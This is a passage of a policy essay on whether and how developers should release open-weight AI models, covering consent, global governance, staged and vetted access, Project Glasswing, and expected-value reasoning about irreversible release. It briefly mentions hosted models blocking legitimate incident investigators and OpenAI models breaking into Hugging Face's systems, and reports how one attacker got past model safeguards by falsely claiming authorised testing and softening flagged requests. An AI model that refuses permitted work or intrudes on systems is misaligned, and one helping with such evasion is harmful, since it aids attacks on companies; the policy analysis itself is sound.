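The region's case is the clearest. According to Hansson, most proposed limits of concern for fatal risks are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The region's risk is above both limits. A developer that averaged the danger over the whole world would report a risk below both and miss the 8 million people in the region, whose risk is a thousand times higher.

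The theories are less helpful about the disaster. Frick and people who count only expected deaths see no difference between it and the independent risks. A contractualist who judges by outcomes, and discounts a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, would even find the disaster a hundred times easier to justify. Many people would find it harder to justify. Hospitals can cope with 800 deaths scattered around the world, but 80,000 at once could overwhelm them and cause further deaths. Hansson adds that expected values are a good guide when many similar events average out, as they do with seat belts, but an extreme disaster may not average out. A developer should therefore report the chance and size of the worst outcomes separately from the expected total.

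Real releases combine all three patterns. Fraud is scattered, an engineered disease would be a single disaster, and attacks on badly protected hospitals would fall mainly on some regions. Nobody has reliable estimates of any of these risks. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that whether it is permissible to impose a risk should depend much less on the size of each person's risk. This approach is appealing for a new model with no record of harm, but a developer without any numbers could easily overlook a risk concentrated in some regions.

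Victims may also be unable to complain afterwards, because they don't know what harmed them. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of disease can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more. If hospital delays after cyberattacks caused 800 of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, no statistic would show it. This is a reason to settle, before the release, what people are owed.

### Who is entitled to a say

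Even if billions of people can't consent individually, they might still have a say collectively. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) examines the idea that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The right to vote normally depends on where people live, which makes sense when neighbours affect each other most. But a released model affects people in every country, so where they live is a poor guide to who should vote on its release.

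Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* points out that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends in turn on who may vote. To avoid this circle, the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. That seems absurd for a local bus timetable, but less so for the release of a near-general model, which could affect nearly everyone.

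Even then, equal votes may not be fair. The 8 million people in the dangerous region are only 0.1 per cent of the world's population, so everyone else could outvote them. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses giving people's votes more weight the more a decision affects them. Weighting votes only by the risk of death would give the region all of them and ignore people elsewhere whom the model might help. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. The region's residents could then save theirs for this decision, if they knew about the danger in time.

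Giving everyone the model does not give them this kind of say. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues compare this to the 1950s, when parents could buy their children a toy laboratory that contained real uranium, but owning one gave families no control over nuclear policy.

*The Right to AI* (2025) proposes four levels of public participation in AI, based on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation. Arnstein's main point was that officials can consult people without giving them any power. A developer that invites comments on a release and then ignores them has only consulted people and should not claim they agreed.

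### Parliaments, assemblies and mosquito releases

National parliaments have the best claim to authorise a release for their own citizens, and they can back their decisions with laws. But if the French parliament approved the release of a Mistral model, it would also expose Kenyans, who cannot vote in France, to its risks. Governments could solve part of this with a treaty, but a government that does not answer to its citizens would be a poor judge of what they accept.

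A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence and debate a question before making recommendations. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens considered the country's abortion law in this way. They recommended a change, and voters approved one in a referendum in May 2018. Irish voters kept the power to decide, but there is no global electorate that could do the same for a worldwide assembly.

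The Global Assembly of 2021, however, brought together 100 people from around the world, chosen by lottery, to discuss climate change. A similar group could consider open weights without depending on Moonshot's or Anthropic's profits. But each member would represent about 80 million people, and there would be a 90 per cent chance that nobody came from our region of 8 million. Large open-weight releases also come too quickly for an assembly to study each one, so it would be better at setting standing rules, such as which abilities no open-weight model should have.

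Trials of modified mosquitoes are a closer comparison. A gene drive is a genetic alteration that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half, so a small release can spread through a wild population and across borders. Researchers hope to use one in mosquitoes to fight malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. Because the researchers cannot get consent from everyone a mosquito might bite, they seek community authorisation, in which a village agrees to the release through meetings and its own representatives. People who take part directly, for example by letting researchers catch mosquitoes in their homes, give individual consent.

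The research group Target Malaria sought this kind of agreement in the village of Bana, in Burkina Faso, before it released about 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes there in 2019. The mosquitoes had no gene drive, and the release was meant as an early step. In August 2025, soon after another release without a gene drive, the country's government ordered the project to stop. The project could still comply because its mosquitoes would die out, but an AI developer cannot comply with a similar order once other people have copied its model's weights.

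It can also be hard to say which community has to agree. In 2016 the company Oxitec planned to release modified mosquitoes, also without a gene drive, at Key Haven in Florida. In a non-binding vote, about 58 per cent of voters in the surrounding county supported the trial, but about 65 per cent of those in Key Haven opposed it. Oxitec eventually released its mosquitoes elsewhere in the county. The developer of an openly released model can't avoid a community that objects, because a public download reaches every community at the same time.

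Malaria researchers also have the advantage that the people they put at risk are largely the ones who would benefit, which makes Hansson's condition much easier to meet. A developer can still copy part of the method by consulting the groups most at risk, such as survivors of sexual abuse or rural hospital staff, before settling on its safeguards. These people could describe their own exposure and suggest remedies, but they could not accept a pandemic risk for everyone else.

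### What the public wants

Surveys show that worry about AI is common but varies by country. In the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 34 per cent of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were concerned and excited equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

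Pew also asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI. The median share who trusted their own country was 55 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. This matters for consent because mostly Chinese developers make the largest open-weight models and American developers make the best closed ones. Most people would apparently not be content to let either government decide for them.

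People in poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* and found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. Across all the countries, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. Someone who wants to protect poorer countries by withholding models should therefore check whether people there want that protection.

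These surveys are about AI in general, so they don't measure opinion on open weights. Someone who fears AI might prefer weights that anyone can inspect to weights that one company controls. A useful poll would have to explain the choice and its likely effects, including that nobody can take the weights back once they are released.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released at the same time, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. Because the institute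 wants a ban, other pollsters should repeat the question.

The statement is about AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, which Kimi K3.1 Pro does not. It does not specify which public has to agree or how anyone would measure its support. But its reasoning also applies to open weights, because once a developer publishes a model powerful enough to endanger everyone, the public can no longer prevent the release by withholding its support.

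### What the UN panel can and cannot authorise

The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI that could inform a worldwide decision but not make one. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets up a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or employer, and they must disclose conflicts of interest. They write a yearly summary of existing research that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel does not cover military AI.

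The panel therefore cannot approve or forbid a release, or consent to one on anybody's behalf. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose subjects include open AI models. It meets for up to two days a year, and its chairs write a summary. Governments can use it to work towards common rules, but it cannot impose any. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures on states, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can each veto them.

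The panel's independence also limits its authority to speak for the public. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed this. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which slows its work but makes it harder for them to disown the findings. They don't approve the AI panel's reports. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

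The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can give governments and the public evidence that does not come only from developers. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warns mainly that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities, and also that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome (UN News, 2026). The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027, and several more near-general models will probably be public by then.

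### Objections to asking for agreement

Developers of closed models do not ask for consent either, so the lack of consent is not a fault specific to open release. Daily Maverick quotes a podcast guest who complained that six people are deciding the future for eight billion "without their consent", referring to the heads of the leading AI companies in general. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems even though OpenAI had not published their weights. A closed company that criticizes its open rivals for acting without consent should have to explain who agreed to its own models.

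If the public turns against a hosted model, a government can have it switched off, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Many people thought that order was a mistake, but it shows that control remained possible. People who object to an open-weight model after its release can at best slow its spread, so it is more important to hear them beforehand. Closed models may still be unacceptable, particularly if the only government able to stop them is one that the people at risk cannot vote for.

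A supporter of release could also reply that withholding a model affects people who were not asked, such as patients at a clinic that would have used it. On the all-affected principle, these people deserve a say too. Utilitarians would count their losses like any others. Hansson, by contrast, begins from a right not to be exposed to risk, and there is no equally obvious right to receive somebody else's model for free. Contractualists fall between the two, because they also count people's claims to be helped. If a patient died for lack of a treatment because a model was withheld, her complaint could be as strong as that of someone killed through a model's misuse. The developer would then need to know how likely each death was and whether the patient could get the same help through hosted access.

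The most practical objection to requiring consent from everyone affected is that no model would ever be released. Any model strong enough to help many people will have at least one determined opponent, and no existing body could overrule that person. The same requirement would also rule out vaccination campaigns and air travel. This is a good reason to reject individual consent as a condition. Requiring approval from a world authority would also block release for now, because no such authority exists.

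But even if affected people have no veto, the developer must still take them into account. It can publish its reasons and its estimates of who bears the risk early enough for outsiders to challenge them. It can also consult the groups most exposed and explain publicly why it accepted or rejected their requests. If a group objects to a serious harm that the developer could easily prevent, the developer should do what the group asks or not publish the weights. For example, survivors might ask it to keep sexual images out of an image model's training data.

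## Compare open release with staged and restricted access

A developer can let people use a model without publishing its weights today. It can run the model on its own servers, for everyone or only for people it has approved. It can also give copies of the weights to a few researchers, or publish them later. Arrangements that keep the weights private are called restricted access. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, deciding before each one whether the last went well enough to continue.

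### Six alternatives to immediate open release

| Option | What the developer can monitor or reverse | Who is left out | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for the public | It can see requests, close accounts and switch the model off | People who cannot pay, live in blocked countries or must keep their data at home | The developer, unless a government overrules it | Criminals disguise their requests, safeguards block honest users, or the service stops |
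| Hosted access for vetted users | The same, and it knows who each user is | Anyone it has not approved, especially small organisations | The developer, sometimes with a government | The developer favours its friends, or a thief uses an approved account |
| Weights shared with chosen researchers | Only what contracts and inspections reveal, and it cannot reverse a leak | Researchers without a well-known employer or secure machines | The developer or a research body | One leak turns it into an open release |
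| Defender-first window | The same as for vetted users until the weights appear, then almost nothing | All other defenders, until the window ends | The developer picks the group and the date | Defenders do not finish in time, or attackers find a substitute first |
| Delayed open release | The same as for hosted access until the weights appear, then almost nothing | Anyone who needs their own copy, until the date | The developer picks the date | Nobody uses the delay to prepare, or a rival publishes first |
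| No release | Its own staff's use of the model | Everyone outside the company | The developer | Someone steals the weights, or the model does harm inside the company |
| Immediate open release, for comparison | Almost nothing | People without the hardware or skills | The developer once, then everyone with a copy | The harm continues after the developer regrets the release |

Hosted access depends on telling honest users from criminals, which can be impossible from their requests alone. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who used the hosted models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help him break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he was testing the companies' security with permission, a claim that nothing in the conversation could confirm or disprove. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its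 rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and carried on.

A developer that vets its users can check this kind of claim. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Vetting can also help honest users. Hugging Face's investigators had to use GLM-5.2 in July 2026 because hosted models blocked their requests. For such cases, Commey suggests an emergency mode in which a developer lifts some safeguards for identified investigators working on one incident, keeps a tamper-evident log and reviews their use afterwards.

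Sharing the weights themselves is riskier, even with a small group, because a developer can't recall a leaked file the way it can cancel a stolen login. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online. If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18 per cent with 200 recipients and about 86 per cent with 2,000.

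Keeping a model private does not remove all the danger. Commey notes that OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in and traced it mainly to a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use.

A defender-first window and a delayed open release both end with public weights, but in a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 was a short delayed release, because anyone could use the hosted model from 16 July 2026 and download the weights eleven days later. If everyone gets full hosted access at once, attackers can start work on the same day as defenders, so delaying the weights protects people only to the extent that monitoring stops the attackers.

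### What GPT-2 showed

The best-known staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released the model in stages. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, 264 days after the announcement.

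OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. We can't tell from one release which explanation is right, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

The release of GPT-2 showed that a developer can release a model in stages and watch what happens between them, but doesn't fully control the timetable. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, two computer science graduates published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Few people could copy a near-general model that cheaply, but rival companies now publish large models within weeks of each other.

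Releasing smaller versions first works best when danger rises gradually with size. If people use a small model to write mediocre spam, its developer can reasonably expect a larger one to write better spam. But if only the largest model can run a whole cyberattack, months of watching the smaller ones would give no warning. A developer would then learn more by giving a few closely monitored users the full model.

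### Which aims need public weights

In 2022, Toby Shevlane gave the name "structured access" to arrangements in which the developer controls how people interact with a model. Users can get answers from the model, and sometimes study or fine-tune it, but they are not free to copy it.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* uses this idea to argue that developers can pursue many of the aims of openness with less risk. Seger and her co-authors consider three aims: letting outsiders evaluate models, speeding up useful progress and spreading control over AI. They propose alternatives including special access for researchers and auditors, secure collaborations and wider public involvement in decisions about AI, but admit that these also have shortcomings. They conclude that developers should initially withhold some highly capable models, though these may become safe to publish as society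 gets better at coping with the risks.

How well staged or restricted access can replace open release depends on the aim. Auditors can test a hosted model thoroughly if the developer gives them enough access. A developer could sometimes protect privacy without open release too, for example by installing a sealed copy inside a hospital's own network, though each extra copy raises the risk of a leak.

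Other aims conflict with the developer's power to refuse access. A developer that keeps this power cannot satisfy a customer who wants a model that nobody can switch off, a researcher who wants to study the model without its maker's approval, or a programmer whom no institution will vouch for. A contract could help with sudden withdrawal, for instance by having a third party hold the weights and pass them to customers if the service ends, but a government could order the third party to keep them. People who object to concentrated power because they reject dependence itself will be dissatisfied even if the developer grants access generously.

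### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began the largest recent test of vetted access in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software; and Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

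By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model found 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. These checks make the results more credible than an unchecked count, though Anthropic published the figures and has an interest in the programme's success.

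Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches. But some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. A serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch, and users then had to install the patch. The figure of 10,000 flaws therefore measures only discovery, the first step towards protecting users.

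In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company began offering open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models, and said it would send engineers to help protect power grids and water systems. A small project can benefit from such a scan even if it has no access to the model and no staff to run it.

### Who was left out

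In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) praised Anthropic for warning others but objected that it had invited no civil society group, trade union or AI accountability organisation. They run an alliance of such organisations, so they have an interest in seeing them invited. A trade union could help decide which services deserve protection first, even if it would probably not find many flaws in Firefox. The companies that benefit from a programme also shouldn't be the only ones to judge it.

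The launch partners had commercial ties to Anthropic too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to its models through their cloud services. They also maintain software that billions of people use, so any sensible list of defenders would include them. The conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to check the list, but it does not show that Anthropic chose badly.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered industries that had been underrepresented, including power, water and healthcare. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reports that BT was the first British company to join publicly, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a few unnamed Indian organisations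 gained access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number were 200,000, the programme's 200 or so members would make up 0.1% of them.

After the US government's order of 12 June shut off Mythos, Anthropic needed official permission to restore it to selected organisations, as Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. A foreign hospital that depends on vetted access therefore needs approval from both the company and its government.

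Uren thinks the debate is becoming pointless because open-weight models are improving so quickly that nobody can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals for long. AISI's measured lag of 4 to 7 months supports his view of the long run. But a temporary restriction can still be worthwhile, depending on how likely defenders are to repair important software before it ends.

### Calculating a head start

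Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender is protected before attackers obtain a substitute or the developer publishes the weights:

chance of a head start = m/(m + s) × (1 − e<sup>−(m + s)t</sup>)

Here *m* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *s* is the rate at which skilled attackers obtain a substitute, and *t* is the length of the window in years. The first part, m/(m + s), is the chance that the defender would finish before the attackers if there were no deadline. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. Multiplying the two is valid because, at constant rates, who finishes first does not depend on when that happens.

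Suppose *m* is 4 and *s* is 0.95. Defenders then take three months on average, and attackers take a little over a year. With no deadline, defenders would finish first 4/4.95, or about 81 per cent, of the time. The chance that either side finishes within a two-week window is only about 17 per cent, so the chance that defenders get a head start is 0.81 × 0.17, or about 14 per cent. A six-month window raises the chance of a head start to about 74 per cent.

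| Defenders' average time to protection | Two weeks | Six months | One year | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (*m* = 4) | 14% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| About 5 months (*m* = 2.5) | 9% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 years (*m* = 0.5) | 2% | 18% | 26% | 34% |

All these rates are illustrative. Commey's baseline for *m* is 2.5, and the main range he tests goes up to 4, so the first row describes fast defenders. The two-week figure matches Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

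The attackers' speed hardly matters in a very short window. If attackers needed six months on average instead of a year, the chance in the first row would still be about 14 per cent after two weeks, but it would fall from 74 to 63 per cent after six months. A developer planning a short window should therefore concentrate on helping defenders finish sooner. The slow defenders in the last row would usually fail even with an unlimited window, so they need engineers and money more than time.

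The formula leaves out the chance that a patch fails or a chosen defender leaks the model, either of which could make a window less useful. It also assumes constant rates, which imply that some defenders finish on the first day. Real defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and get people to install it, so a two-week window may protect even fewer people than the table suggests.

The result also applies only to defenders who benefit from early access. If the chosen group maintains software used by half of all hospitals, a 74 per cent chance of a head start for that software means that, on average, about 37 per cent of all hospitals get one. This is a good reason to choose companies that supply many hospitals, as Anthropic did when it admitted software vendors.

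### Four policies compared

Commey then compares four policies by adding up their benefits and subtracting their harms, including a one-time penalty for irreversible releases. The first, "controlled access", covers hosted and vetted use. Under the other three, the developer publishes the weights after a period when defenders get access first, immediately with default safeguards, or immediately with hardly any safeguards. He tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, such as how quickly attackers find substitutes and how much casual misuse a release would cause.

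| Policy | Score under the baseline assumptions | Share of combinations in which it is best | Where it tends to do best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights | −1.07 | 31.3% | Misuse is fairly high, but wide defensive access is valuable |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% | Misuse is moderate and many defenders contribute |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% | Misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes |
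| Immediate open weights with few safeguards | −1.96 | 6.8% | Misuse is so low that safeguards mostly get in the way |

Each policy is best under some assumptions, so nobody can defend one policy for every model. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best 32.3 per cent of the time, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent. With a narrower range, controlled access came out best only 7.7 per cent of the time. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right, and an analyst could favour either side by choosing the range.

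The baseline window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. He also assumes throughout that open weights bring at least as much general benefit as controlled access. Someone who thinks hosted models already provide nearly all the benefits would reject the stronger forms of that assumption, and controlled access does much better when open weights add little benefit.

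He considers the case where both attackers and defenders need time to put published weights to use. Under the baseline assumptions, immediate safeguarded release is then better than giving defenders access first only if defenders are quicker than skilled attackers. A developer that expects hospitals to be slower than criminals therefore has a reason to give the hospitals' suppliers early access.

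### What makes gatekeeping fair

A developer that restricts access decides who gets protection first, and some of the people it turns away may suffer attacks as a result. Health insurers face a similar problem when they refuse to pay for treatments. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that people will disagree about which refusals are right, so insurers should at least publish relevant reasons, let patients appeal and accept outside enforcement. These conditions suit AI developers too.

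Published criteria let organisations know whether to apply and let outsiders check for favouritism. Anthropic published some of its criteria in June. New partners had to meet its security requirements, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Counting potential victims makes sense for a developer trying to prevent as much harm as possible, but a strict 100-million threshold would exclude the software that runs every hospital in a country of 10 million people. A fairer rule would also consider how much each person stands to lose and whether they have any other protection.

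Applicants also need to know why they were refused. A water company that fails a security check can then fix the problem and apply again, while one refused because the developer considers it unimportant may want to appeal. Appeals should go to someone who doesn't sell the model, and they have to be quick. A two-week window would hardly leave time for an appeal, so the developer should settle applications before the window opens. Anthropic's June announcement included no appeal route.

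Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use a public list of partners to choose targets. That may be why the Indian organisations remain unnamed. An independent auditor could see the full list, and the developer could publish how many applications it received and accepted, by country and industry.

Poorer countries need reserved places because they are likely to do badly in an open competition. Their hospitals have fewer security staff and are less likely to have contacts at the developer. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) calls for an end to "arbitrary, unilateral restrictions" on advanced AI, and for binding accountability in place of symbolic consultation. A reserved place would be of little use without computing credits and people to install the repairs. If an organisation can't use the model safely, the developer could scan its software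 and help fix any flaws.

Finally, restrictions should have an end date, because a developer can profit from keeping them. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income even when it no longer makes anyone safer. Anthropic said in June that it would release models like Mythos generally once it had developed strong enough safeguards. About a week later it opened such a model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports. A developer that sets such a condition should say beforehand which tests the safeguards must pass, so outsiders can judge whether it has met the condition.

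Commey would end a defender-first window when results such as tested patches and protected systems are in place, since a fixed date can arrive before anyone is safer. But a developer could use unfinished patches as an excuse to wait forever. The developer could combine these conditions with a deadline, so that the restriction lapses on a set date unless an independent reviewer agrees to extend it. For a model whose weights might do serious harm, the deadline should lift only the limit on who may use the hosted version. Publishing the weights needs a separate decision, because a developer can close hosted access again if it has made a mistake, but it can't recall published weights.

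## Decide whether an irreversible release is justified under uncertainty

A developer usually has to decide on an irreversible release before it knows how dangerous the model is. It could pick the option with the best average result, refuse any option that risks a disaster, or give up some benefit to keep the ability to decide later. Each of these rules leads to bad decisions in some cases.

### Expected value and precaution

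An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model would bring the world 10 units of benefit a month for 24 months, after which something better replaces it. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a loss of 1,000. The benefits total 240 and the expected loss is 100, so releasing now is worth 140, compared with 0 for never releasing.

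This answer depends on the 10 per cent, which nobody can measure. At 25 per cent, publishing would be worth −10. Experts can also be too sure of their estimates. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the example of an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The physicists expected a yield of 6 megatons and thought anything from 4 to 8 possible. The bomb yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Predicting what millions of strangers will do with a model is probably even harder.

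The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to the possibility that AI destroys humanity, and argues that the alarm among leading experts is already enough to trigger it. Small island states argued similarly about climate change in the 1990s, when the science was less settled, because they might have been destroyed by the time they had proof.

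But the precautionary principle is little help when releasing a model and withholding it both carry serious dangers. Microsoft's July letter warns that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", and permanent control of AI by a few people would also be irreversible damage. Someone could therefore invoke the principle against either choice. Expert alarm about AI in general also doesn't show that a particular model is dangerous.

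A stricter version of precaution is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the example, publishing could leave the world 760 worse off, while never publishing changes nothing, so this rule would forbid publication even if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible decision can be valuable because the decision-maker may learn something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a government that can clear a forest for farming, preserve it forever or wait. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, it keeps the forest, worth a total of 320. If the forest proves less valuable, the government clears it and gets 140 instead of the 60 from keeping it. Waiting is therefore better than promising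 to preserve the forest forever. Similarly, a developer that may later learn that publication is safe does better to postpone release than to rule it out permanently.

A developer that learns nothing during a delay only loses the benefits of publishing sooner. If the developer in the example spends six months testing its model, 18 months of benefits remain, worth 180. With a perfect test, it publishes in the 90 per cent of cases where the model is safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 180, or 162.

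If the test catches only half of dangerous models, the developer publishes in 95 per cent of cases. The expected benefits are then 171, but there is still a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000, so waiting is worth 121. If *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, then:

value of waiting = 180 × (1 − 0.1*d*) − 100 × (1 − *d*) = 80 + 82*d*

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 |
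| Publish now | 140 |
| Wait six months and learn nothing | 80 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of dangerous models | 121 |
| Wait for a test that catches 73 per cent | 140 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 162 |

The test has to catch about 73 per cent of dangerous models for waiting to be as good as publishing now. Even a test that caught every dangerous model would be no better than publishing now if it permanently blocked 14 per cent of safe ones.

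A developer that doesn't trust the 10 per cent figure can still work out the probability at which its decision would change. Waiting for a perfect test is better than publishing now if the chance of danger is above 7.3 per cent. Below that, the six months of lost benefits outweigh the expected loss the test would prevent. If the possible loss were 10,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.6 per cent. The developer then only has to judge whether the chance of danger is above or below the threshold, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

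### Learning while the weights stay private

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is only partly true for AI models. Researchers can test a private model for dangerous abilities, but nobody can observe how thousands of outsiders will modify it until they have it. A developer that simply leaves its model on a server may learn very little in six months.

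*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three options for companies considering AI adoption: committing at once, waiting, and paying for a limited trial. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business, which it could learn from a trial at a limited cost.

Hosted access can serve as such a trial. Suppose it provides 6 of the 10 units of monthly benefit, and monitoring prevents the large loss. Six months of hosted access then adds 36 units of benefit, so the test needs to catch only 29 per cent of dangerous models for the wait to break even. The developer would also have to pay skilled people to attack altered copies of the model, because ordinary hosted use shows only what people do while the safeguards are in place.

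*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, citing Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, cautions that a delay preserves a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a decision still to make. A developer with poor security may lose the choice if thieves publish its weights. A developer that has already promised a release date may run tests without intending to act on the results.

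Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD discusses this problem for climate policy, where waiting avoids irrecoverable spending but allows more warming. Similarly, a patient could die because a model was withheld. In the example, a perfect test would lose its whole advantage if the six-month delay carried a 2.2 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 1,000 that immediate publication would have prevented.

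### How a rival's release changes the sum

Now suppose a rival will publish an equally useful and equally dangerous model in six months, whatever the developer does. Publishing now then adds only six months of benefits, worth 60, and exposes the world to the danger six months earlier. If a disaster is equally likely in each of the 24 months, the earlier exposure adds a quarter of the expected loss, or 25. Publishing now is therefore worth 35. Waiting for a perfect test is worth nothing, because the result can't stop the rival. If the rival's release is uncertain, publishing now is the better choice when the probability of that release is above about 39 per cent.

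If the rival has removed the dangerous abilities from its model, however, publishing now would be worth −40. The rival's model would still replace the benefits of the developer's model after six months, but the developer's release would add the whole expected loss of 100. A developer that expects a rival to publish therefore needs to compare the models' dangerous abilities as well as their general scores.

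Commey analyses a related case in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding the developer's model does not weaken that state, but it may deprive defenders of a tool. Publishing is better if its yearly benefits, minus the harm from additional casual misuse, exceed the discount rate multiplied by the one-time irreversible loss. With his illustrative discount rate of 35 per cent and loss of 0.38, the net benefit has to exceed about 0.13 a year. Anyone using the formula has to supply their own estimate of the irreversible loss.

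### Models that can act and do research on their own

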